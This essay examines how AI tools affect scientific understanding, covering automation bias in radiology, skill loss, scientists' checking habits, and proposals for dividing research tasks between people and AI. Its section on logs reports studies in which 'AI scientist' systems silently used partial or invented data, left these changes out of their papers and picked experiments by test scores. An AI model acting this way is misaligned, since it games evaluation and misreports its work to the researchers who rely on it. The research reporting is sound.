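Mathematicians have a reason to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they know that they don't yet understand it. Researchers lack this reason when they wrongly believe that they understand a result. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call such beliefs illusions of understanding. They think AI tools encourage these illusions because scientists are inclined to treat the tools as partners free of human limits and biases.

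### Three illusions of understanding

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. It can arise when scientists mistake a model's accurate predictions for an explanation. The oncologist in the tumour laboratory, for example, might find relapse less mysterious now that the network can predict it, although nobody there can say what the tumours in the fifth group have in common.

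Messeri and Crockett based this prediction on earlier psychology. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding higher, even though they received no explanation. People who search the internet for explanations also tend to mistake what they can look up for what they know, and students overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with AI's help. The prediction extrapolates from these findings to scientists working in their own fields.

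The *illusion of exploratory breadth* affects whole fields. Scientists may study only the hypotheses that AI handles well, while believing that they are exploring every testable hypothesis. The finding that AI papers cover less ground than others fits the prediction that research will narrow. It is more doubtful that scientists overlook this narrowing. When Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, the scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, so at least some of them have noticed a change.

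The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's, when it carries the assumptions of its developers and training data. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the example of a commercial program that selected American patients for extra care, using past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, their share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program's users couldn't see that it measured illness by spending, but this doesn't prove that they believed it was neutral.

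Messeri and Crockett also expect people to trust AI more because it seems objective. One experiment in Sánchez's review counts against this. Experimenters gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told them it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

### Following wrong suggestions

Experimenters can test critical judgement more directly by giving people a wrong suggestion and seeing whether they reject it. Those who accept it against their own evidence show *automation bias*.

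In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

A later experiment looked at false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), reading each scan once with the AI's findings and once without. The table gives the results of both experiments by level of experience. Of the brain scans, it includes only those on which the AI raised a false alarm.

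| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience partly protected readers in the first experiment and apparently fully protected them in the second, but the second result rests on only 30 readings with AI by very experienced readers. The mammography figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap in the table may come from the help that right suggestions gave rather than harm from the wrong ones. The AI was fictitious, and the radiologists' answers affected no patients.

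Other experiments give less reason to rely on expertise. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases that the AI missed, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

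These mixed results may depend on how easily a reader can check the AI's suggestion. An experienced neuroradiologist can look at an artery the AI has marked and see that it is only an unusual branch. But if the AI has marked nothing, the reader has to search the whole image again to find what it missed. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for differences between kinds of diagnosis, but nobody has tested it directly. If this explanation is right, even long experience would not help the tumour laboratory's pathologist much with the fifth group, since she has nothing to check it against.

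The total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose readers are correct with probability r after a right suggestion and w after a wrong one, and the AI is right with probability a. Their overall accuracy is then

ar + (1 − a)w

In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers were correct in 79.7% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The AI was right in 70% of the last 40 cases, which gives these readers an overall accuracy of 62%. If it were right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be 77%. For very experienced readers, the two figures are 71% and 80%. The higher figures assume that readers stay equally alert as errors become rarer, which is probably optimistic. A better model would reduce the number of wrong diagnoses, but readers would still miss many of the errors it made.

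Following AI is often right. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, while the number of readings fell by 44%. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

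Good judgement depends on disagreeing with AI in the right cases, so the rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether people are still thinking critically.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

People need skill to recognise a wrong suggestion, and they may not acquire it if AI does the work they would have learned from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding exercises with it. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write full, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

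On average, the programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, a skill people need to find mistakes in AI's code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

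The screen recordings revealed six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using AI | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Let AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
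| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The programmers who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who let it do everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with and might have scored well anyway. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but not that asking better questions would have prevented the loss.

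In the trial, programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, which suggests that AI did not give them a strong illusion of explanatory depth. However, they gave these ratings in the same final stage as the quiz. They may have learned from the quiz what they had missed, and scientists at work rarely get such a test.

Experts can also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI into colonoscopy. They compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

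This result is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than the trial with programmers. The study didn't assign endoscopists or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study also can't show whether the loss would last. If AI caused the loss, endoscopists might have formed a habit of waiting for the prompt, which they could perhaps break quickly. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after relying on AI.

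Messeri and Crockett suggest that the risks may be low when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves given enough time, such as writing code. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that the risks will stay low, because the endoscopists were experts at the task when they started using AI but may not remain so.

### What scientists say and do

Doctors and programmers may behave differently from scientists, who choose their own problems and usually have more time. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and their co-authors (2026) observed 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, from fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and labour history. The participants explored a body of literature with AI tools and looked for research questions, thinking aloud as they worked.

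Seven of the 15 worried that the tools' answers sounded equally confident whether or not a question had a clear answer. Nine objected that they couldn't tell where the information came from or how the tools selected what was relevant. A neuroscientist complained about citations to real papers that had no connection with her subject. A check for invented references wouldn't catch these. Eleven felt they had to keep re-establishing their trust in the tools by checking.

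All 15 had ways of compensating. Ten used AI for organising material and other tasks that didn't directly affect their scholarly judgements. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Some judged articles by whether they recognised the authors. This saves time, but it means assessing the authors' reputation instead of the claim, and it doesn't help newcomers who don't yet know the names.

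These researchers hadn't given up their critical judgement. But they knew someone was watching, they worked in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, and many had learned to do research before AI tools became common. The study also recorded how they checked but didn't measure how many errors they missed.

Records of everyday use avoid the problem that people may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or a revision. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when a request required more scientific expertise. This is encouraging, because errors are probably harder to rule out in such work. But when looking for a new research direction,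 the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. They were more likely to supply their own idea when developing a specific question.

The third is hard to interpret as a measure of care, because the chats show when a scientist asks ChatGPT to check its own work but not when a scientist checks an answer in the laboratory. The study comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, suggests that scientists spend a good deal of time checking AI's output. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In Hall (2026), *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu adds that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For somebody who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter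 is an hour and 45 minutes.

About 44% of the scientists also said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Checking, in the broader sense that includes experiments, has become the bottleneck because a biologist who gets ten ideas from AI in an afternoon may need months to test one. Mathematicians can check a formal proof much faster. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the hours they reported from memory are only rough estimates.

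None of these studies planted errors in scientists' own projects and counted how many they found. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) comes closer to their real work, because it asked scientists to judge hypotheses related to their own papers. Some hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI, and the scientists rated how novel, testable and likely to be true they were. They also checked AI's summaries of their work. Only 0.3% called its account of a paper's context and puzzle a hallucination, and only 1.4% said so of the hypotheses it had extracted. Scientists are best placed to notice mistakes about their own papers, so these low figures suggest that the summaries were largely accurate. They don't show what the same scientists would accept about a subject they know less well.

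Another limitation is that the experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models. The results therefore can't show how often scientists now encounter wrong answers, though they are more informative about how people react to them. A stronger model's errors may even be harder to notice, because people have had less practice at finding them. Shen and Tamkin also expect a larger loss of learning when AI agents do a whole task alone, since people no longer need to think about what to ask.

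### Errors that only the logs reveal

Even careful readers can miss an error that leaves no trace in the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can carry out a machine learning project from the first idea to the written paper. They invented the task, sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen it in their training data. They also randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%.

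In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, although its instructions included code for loading the full set. Four of these runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change, and the papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes too. The flipped labels made 100% accuracy impossible, but a reader who didn't know about them would have thought the result was excellent.

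Both systems also used test results to decide which experiments to pursue or report. Researchers are supposed to set the test data aside until the end, because the best of many attempts may have scored well by luck. The tumour laboratory would have done the same if it had tried 50 versions of its network on the third hospital's patients and published only the one with the largest difference in relapse rates.

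To measure this, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked by their results on the other data. They then reversed the test scores so that the worst experiment had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to look for four kinds of error in the systems' projects: poorly chosen benchmark datasets, data leakage, misused performance measures, and experiments selected by their test results. When it had only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the code and full logs, it was right 74% of the time. It found 78% of the errors, but also raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had such an error, then out of 1,000 projects it would correctly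 flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. People would still have to check the flagged projects, but there would be 348 of them instead of 1,000.

The systems ran on models that are now old, and Luo and colleagues planted some of the errors themselves, so their results don't show how common such errors are in AI-written papers today. Having the logs should still help with newer models, because readers can't check discarded experiments that a paper doesn't mention.

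Doctors had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to flag patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays showed that the program identified only a third of the cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors hadn't recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time, and a doctor could judge every alert sensibly without knowing how often the alerts were right overall.

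### What would remain if the model never erred

People could lose skills even if they used a model that never made mistakes. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial could write correct code for both tasks, and the programmers who just pasted it in learned little. Endoscopists could likewise stop searching carefully if an AI always found the adenomas, which would put their patients at risk when the system was unavailable.

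Messeri and Crockett argue that better models wouldn't remove the illusions of understanding either, and that more human-like ones might make them worse. This is plausible for two of the three illusions. The oncologist could receive a correct prediction for every patient and wrongly believe that this explained the relapses, and researchers in a field could still ask only the questions that their model answers well. The argument is less clear for the illusion of objectivity, because it depends on what counts as an error. A program can predict spending perfectly and still be a bad way to choose patients for extra care.

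Scientists would also still have to spend time on checking, unless they could be sure that the model never erred.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is an obvious remedy, but it didn't fully protect physicians in a trial that Sánchez reviews. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult a language model about six written cases. For some of them, the experimenters had put serious errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

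Explanations may not help researchers much in keeping their critical judgement. Sánchez warns that post hoc explanations can increase people's trust without improving their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

A more promising remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. The other two were a delay before the AI's suggestion and a button to reveal it. As a group, the three measures reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing them the suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

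Experts who record their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice don't necessarily become better at telling good advice from bad. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that recording a judgement first made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. Agreeing less often would help if the model were poor, but could do more harm than good if it were very accurate. The extra step didn't lengthen the task.

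In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and a co-author (2026) propose a broader practice of stopping to question AI's contributions. The practice is meant to prevent *verification debt*, which builds up when researchers carry unchecked AI output into later claims and decisions. They outline how to evaluate whether it improves checking and independent understanding, so its effect is still an open question.

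Any such practice depends on people following it when nobody is watching. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

The tumour laboratory could fairly easily test whether its pathologist defers to the network. The computer scientist could show her slides from the four familiar subtypes, for which laboratory tests have already settled the answer. A few slides would carry a wrong label, others the right one, and the rest none. If she did worse with a wrong label than with none, the laboratory would have reason to hide the network's labels until she had written down her own. It couldn't run the same test on the fifth group, because nobody has an independent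 answer to compare with hers.

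## Which research tasks should stay with people?

The tumour laboratory could let AI do everything from choosing the next question to writing the paper, and stop asking for its pathologist's judgement rather than protect it. Heidari and Mohseni propose a test for deciding which of these tasks to hand over to AI.

### A two-part test

The test follows from their principle that science should aim at lasting human understanding in the service of human ends. Researchers may delegate a task to AI if they can meet two conditions:

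1. *Human understanding.* The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so in the future.
2. *Human direction.* Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Understanding is required of the scientific community as a whole, so the oncologist doesn't have to read code as long as enough other scientists can. The people whom research affects, and the institutions that represent them, share in directing it by deciding its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and answer to their colleagues for these decisions. Some choices concern both groups. For example, the laboratory makes a technical choice when it decides how heavily to weigh missed patients against false alarms, but patients may reasonably want a say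 in it.

Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research, using an extended version of CRediT, a standard list of roles that many publishers use to record who did what.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses and gives reasons | The choice depends on what people value |
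| Choosing a method | Propose methods, criticise the team's choice | Researchers adopt only methods they understand | People can't check a method they don't understand |
| Carrying it out | Whatever doesn't produce the understanding | Beginners work without AI until competent | New researchers learn by doing the work |
| Checking one's own results | Nearly everything, including fixing bugs | Researchers understand any fix that changes a result | Checking adds little understanding by itself |
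| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | A named author answers for each conclusion | People form their understanding here |
| Writing | Expand, polish and comment on a draft | Authors work out the argument first | Writing helps authors develop their ideas |
| Evaluating others' work | Check statistics, code and references; replicate studies | A named reviewer judges the central argument | Review tests whether other people can follow the work |
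| Supervising | Help beginners with tasks such as checking | Senior scientists decide when a beginner is competent | Skills have to pass to the next generation |

These verdicts are defaults that each field can adapt. The third verdict depends on where the understanding comes from. In a systematic review, which gathers and compares all the studies on a question, Heidari and Mohseni think understanding comes mainly from comparing the studies, so AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so an AI interviewer would change the research.

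This distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Someone who reads 3,000 abstracts to find 40 relevant studies also learns what the field has neglected, which may affect how they later compare the studies. A team may not discover how much it learned from a task until it has stopped doing it. That is a reason to delegate tasks to models gradually and have someone keep doing them by hand.

### Predicting the result before running the model

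In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, the physicist Larry Engelhardt (2026) divides computational work between students and AI agents. Agents can now write a simulation, run it and plot the results, so a student can submit good work without understanding it. Engelhardt therefore teaches students to follow a fixed order: specify the problem, predict the result, delegate the computation to an agent, verify the output, interpret it and repeat.

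Suppose a student asks an agent to simulate a ball thrown at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, with air resistance. Without air, the ball would travel

R = v² sin(2θ) / g = 400 / 9.81 ≈ 41 metres

A researcher writes down that the answer must be less than 41 metres. If the agent returns a smooth curve that ends at 47 metres, she knows before reading any code that something is wrong. If the curve ends at 33 metres, she still has to check it. Switching off the air resistance should give 41 metres, and halving the time step should hardly change the answer. Engelhardt lists nine kinds of check, including units, conservation of energy and comparison with experiment. Asking the same model again is among the weakest checks, because the model is likely to repeat its systematic errors.

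Physicists have used program libraries for decades without reading the code. Engelhardt thinks they can do so because millions of other people use the same code and would have noticed a systematic error. A simulation that an agent has just written has only one user, who has to do all the checking. Engelhardt concludes that people can safely delegate a computation only if they can still validate its output.

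Five tasks should stay with the scientist: posing the problem, choosing the physical model and answering for its assumptions, making the prediction, specifying the checks, and taking final responsibility. Engelhardt holds that better AI won't weaken the case for keeping the problem, the physical model and the responsibility with the scientist. Scientists should also specify the checks, because an AI system shouldn't decide what counts as evidence of its own correctness. Using another company's AI model for the checks might partly avoid this circularity, but different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

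Engelhardt's rule is more permissive than the two-part test in one respect. It would let mathematicians delegate a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they can validate the proof with independent checkers. Heidari and Mohseni would add that the community still has to work out why the theorem is true. But they let AI generate test cases for work that researchers understand, whereas Engelhardt wants people to specify the checks.

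There is little evidence so far that the method works. Engelhardt tests students in a ten-minute conversation about their own project, with questions such as which plots would change if the mass doubled. An early version ran for one semester in two courses, with three and five students. Engelhardt calls it an untested assumption that a short period of coding by hand teaches students enough to catch an agent's errors. Decades of research on calculators are somewhat encouraging, since calculators did no harm when teachers deliberately kept up pupils' number sense. But the comparison is limited because agents can return plausible wrong answers and working calculators don't.

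### May AI suggest the question?

Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, allow AI to help with literature searches, hypotheses, research design, choice of methods, code and data analysis, as long as authors disclose its use. They reserve other tasks for people: coming up with the initial idea and research question, drawing the final conclusions, assessing bias and data quality, and listing all of a study's limitations. Their principle is "augmentation without abdication", and they argue that human control must mean more than approving a process that machines have largely directed.

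In the proposal that AI may generate hypotheses but not ideas, a hypothesis is a possible answer to a question that somebody has already asked. One example involves CAR T cells, which are immune cells that scientists engineer to attack cancer. People have asked which molecules on tumours would work as targets for these cells. AI can search public data and nominate candidates, which scientists then test in experiments.

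The tumour laboratory's fifth group doesn't fit this division well. The team asked how the tumours fall into groups, and the network's answer raised the question of why some of these patients relapse so often, which nobody had thought to ask. If AI may not suggest research questions, the laboratory would apparently have to ignore its most interesting result. Heidari and Mohseni handle the case better, because they let AI suggest a question as long as a named person decides whether to pursue it.

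Branas and Levine worry that models recycle their training data, so research that starts from a model's questions will become repetitive. That argument depends on a limit of current AI that may not last, and the evidence on novelty is mixed. They make a stronger argument about independence. If a hundred laboratories ask the same model what to study, they may all pursue the same idea, and if it is wrong, few people will be working on an alternative. This could happen even if the model's suggestions were excellent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which favours automation, also warns of a "cognitive monoculture" and calls for research on whether AI scientists systematically prefer certain ideas.

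Their ban on letting AI assess quality or identify limitations seems too strict. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model the logs of automated projects, it found most of the errors, and authors would be foolish to ignore a list of such errors. They can still decide which errors are real and look for others.

Heidari and Mohseni call for human judgement to remain mandatory in peer review, and for senior scientists to keep training their successors through a kind of apprenticeship. Both recommendations draw on a 2026 article in *PNAS* by Hochberg and Thrall, which warns that science may reorganise around AI evaluators. If AI decided which papers succeed, scientists would have reason to write for it, even if people had chosen every research question.

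### The case for artificial scientists

Some scientists think these restrictions would waste much of what AI can offer. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, want to develop systems in which several AI agents work like a research group. One agent proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a fourth coordinates the work. In a demonstration, their prototype Denario found on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of physical inconsistency.

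Jimenez and colleagues argue that many fields have far more possible models than people can examine. Scientists use intuition to pick a few promising ones and leave the rest unexplored, while AI could test these models systematically. Jimenez and colleagues borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "the adjacent possible" for ideas within reach of what scientists already know. They think that most published research explores this area and that AI does this superbly. If AI took over this work, people would create new concepts, decide which possibilities matter and take responsibility for the direction of research.

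This is a poor basis for a permanent division of labour, because nobody knows whether AI will remain worse at creating concepts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude may already contain new concepts, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well enough to tell. The case for keeping the other two tasks with people is stronger, because it depends less on whether people or AI are more capable.

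*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes much of how science works to human limits. For example, papers are short enough for people to read, and disciplines exist because nobody can master all of science. AI scientists could consider vast numbers of competing hypotheses without tiring and share what they learn instantly. They would form worldwide communities with people, in which virtual research councils allocate resources. Councils that no accountable people controlled would violate Heidari and Mohseni's condition on direction.

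Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, also want autonomous artificial scientists, but expect people to set the grand directions and allocate resources. They disagree with Heidari and Mohseni mainly about understanding. Krenn's programs design physics experiments, and one found more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones. Physicists can confirm this by calculation, but after studying the designs for half a year, Krenn and his collaborators still couldn't see the general idea behind them.

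It would be hard to argue against discovering these designs. The two-part test allows it, since the designs can count as verified while people try to understand them. But Krenn and Champion expect such cases to become common, and in some fields understanding might never catch up with discovery. They suggest building AI teachers that explain discoveries, set exercises and check whether people have understood. They also ask what would motivate scientists who had become passive students.

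Researchers can sometimes make a discovery easier to understand by choosing the form of the answer before the search begins. Krenn's group did this with another of its programs, Theseus, and delegated the search. According to Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. With this in mind, the group designed Theseus to describe quantum experiments as simple graphs and to remove every unnecessary part. People can usually understand its solutions at once, and in one case they immediately saw how to extend a solution to more complex quantum systems. The tumour laboratory could similarly ask an agent to search for groups that can be defined with five genes or fewer.

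### What the tumour laboratory may hand over

The laboratory would easily pass the test if it used the network only to sort tumours into the four familiar subtypes. Pathologists can explain those subtypes and contest any classification, as long as hospitals keep training people to recognise them. But with the fifth group, the network did the part of the work that normally produces understanding, because discovering a subtype is mostly a matter of deciding what its tumours have in common. The laboratory can therefore report that the group predicts relapse, but must label the finding as not yet understood.

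For its next study, the laboratory could proceed as follows.

- *The question.* An AI agent lists 40 possible studies of the fifth group. The oncologist chooses one after hearing from patients, who may care more about avoiding useless chemotherapy than about the biology of relapse.
- *The method.* The agent proposes three ways to test whether the group exists at a fourth hospital. The computer scientist and the statistician adopt one that they can defend to a referee.
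- *The work.* The agent writes the code, runs the network and compares the relapse rates. A new doctoral student first does a small version of the analysis by hand.
- *The checks.* The team decides that the agent should look for late freezing, data leakage and errors in the patient records. The agent can do the searching and fix a mislabelled plot. If a correction changes the relapse rates, the statistician has to understand it.
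- *The meaning.* The pathologist and the oncologist write down what they think the result means before they ask the agent for other interpretations.

The team should also record a prediction before the agent opens the new data. Suppose the fourth hospital has 500 tumours. If the fifth group is as common there as at the third hospital, it will contain about 45 of them. The record might read:

1. The frozen network will place between 30 and 60 tumours in the fifth group.
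2. The share of patients who relapse within three years will be at least 10 percentage points higher in that group than among the others.
3. Samples that the hospital froze late will be no more than 5 percentage points more common in the group than elsewhere.
4. If the second prediction fails, we will not recommend the group as a guide to treatment. If the third fails, we will investigate late freezing before publishing anything.

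The statistician can work out how often the second prediction would mislead the team. At the third hospital, 48% of the fifth group and 22% of the others relapsed. If those are the true rates, the difference at the fourth hospital will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 45 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 455) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 percentage points. A true difference of 26 points would then fall below 10 only about 2% of the time. If the group made no difference and 22% of all patients relapsed, a gap of 10 points or more would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. An agent can do this calculation in a moment, but the team has to decide whether those risks are acceptable. It would need a stricter threshold if doctors planned to change patients' treatment.

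If the team keeps a dated copy of its prediction where the agent can't access it, the team can't adjust its expectations to fit the result. The copy also protects the team from being swayed by a fluent explanation, because a good language model can plausibly explain a difference of 26 points or no difference at all.

### Choices that nobody can observe

Other people can check when the team filed its prediction, but not whether the oncologist really chose among the 40 studies or just took the one the agent ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni accept that no rule can settle this, so they ask that a named researcher give reasons for the choice and have real authority to reject the agent's proposal. Colleagues can then question her in the usual places, such as talks, grant panels and peer review.

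This works better for understanding than for direction. Engelhardt points out that students who rehearse with AI until they can answer unexpected questions have learned what the course was meant to teach. But if the oncologist picks the top study without thinking and learns the reasons for it afterwards, those reasons didn't influence her choice. The agent effectively chose the study, even though she can defend it.

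Heidari's disclosure shows how much outsiders depend on researchers to be honest about their use of AI. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft of the paper without AI, but the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. The test allows this because both authors can explain and defend the wording, but readers couldn't have discovered Claude's role from the text.

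A laboratory can test whether its members follow an agent's ranking by sometimes showing them the agent's ten best proposals in random order, without scores. Someone who ignored the order would choose the first one about 10% of the time. If the laboratory's members chose it 60% of the time, they would mostly be accepting whatever came first. The test wouldn't reveal how they made any particular choice, and people who knew about it might be more careful than usual.

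Even attentive people may let AI determine what they think about. *Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Judgment* warns that when reviewers read an AI summary before the manuscript, the first problem listed in the summary often becomes the first one they consider. A reviewer could then write the entire report themselves and still miss a flaw that the summary left out.

### When approval becomes a formality

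A person with the authority to reject proposals also needs time to judge them. *AI and the PI*, a paper about the principal investigators who run laboratories, describes analyses that arrive quickly and look polished but come with little explanation of why they answer the research question. If the oncologist receives 40 analyses a week and needs half an hour to judge each, she will spend 20 hours on them. With 200, she would need 100 hours, so she would have to sign off on most of them unread.

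Peer review has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that no community of human reviewers could evaluate ten times as many papers as today. Journals might use AI to review papers that AI has written, and other AI-written papers might then cite them, with little human judgement at any point.

Jimenez and colleagues suggest concentrating human attention on actions with serious consequences. Before an AI system starts a physical experiment, makes an irreversible intervention or releases an agent that can modify itself, a person would have to give explicit permission, and the system would log it. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how this should work in an everyday laboratory. A log can show that someone clicked a button, but not that they understood what they were permitting. It would help to limit how many approvals each person may give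 in a day and to ask for a sentence explaining each one, although people can have AI write it.

### When the model chooses better

People may also have worse judgement than the models they overrule. *At the heart of peer review* (Yu, 2026) discusses a study of a clinical journal in which language models agreed with the editors' final decisions 67.5% of the time and human reviewers agreed 71.9% of the time, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the models non-inferior. The AI reviews also scored higher for focus, balance and precision, and took minutes instead of a median of 17 days. Yu questions the use of editors' decisions as the standard. Agreement with an editor doesn't show that a reviewer has recognised good science, and editors may agree with the human reviewers because they read those reviews before deciding. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that people are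 clearly better reviewers.

Heidari and Mohseni would let people overrule AI as long as they do so openly, so that others can object, but don't ask them to disregard better proposals. Heidari and Mohseni also describe choosing among thousands of drug candidates as a judgement about what we care about, which is only partly true. People have to decide whether they want a drug that lengthens life or one with milder side effects. But which candidate is most likely to have the desired effect is a question of fact, and a model may be better at identifying it.

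Suppose that 15 of every 50 drug candidates chosen by the model succeed, compared with 10 of every 50 chosen by the oncologist. If she insisted on choosing every candidate herself, patients would lose five useful drugs for every 50 tested, and nobody would gain any control over the aims of the research. She controls those aims by deciding what counts as success, and she can leave the forecasting to the model as long as somebody keeps comparing its forecasts with the results.

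### Competitors who do not hold back

Laboratories that follow these recommendations may lose out to others that don't. Ross King says in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* that scientists in almost any field who don't use AI are no longer competitive. The two-part test allows a great deal of AI use, but it slows some work down. A doctoral student who spends six months learning to do an analysis by hand may publish less than one who lets an agent do it, and then lose a job to that person.

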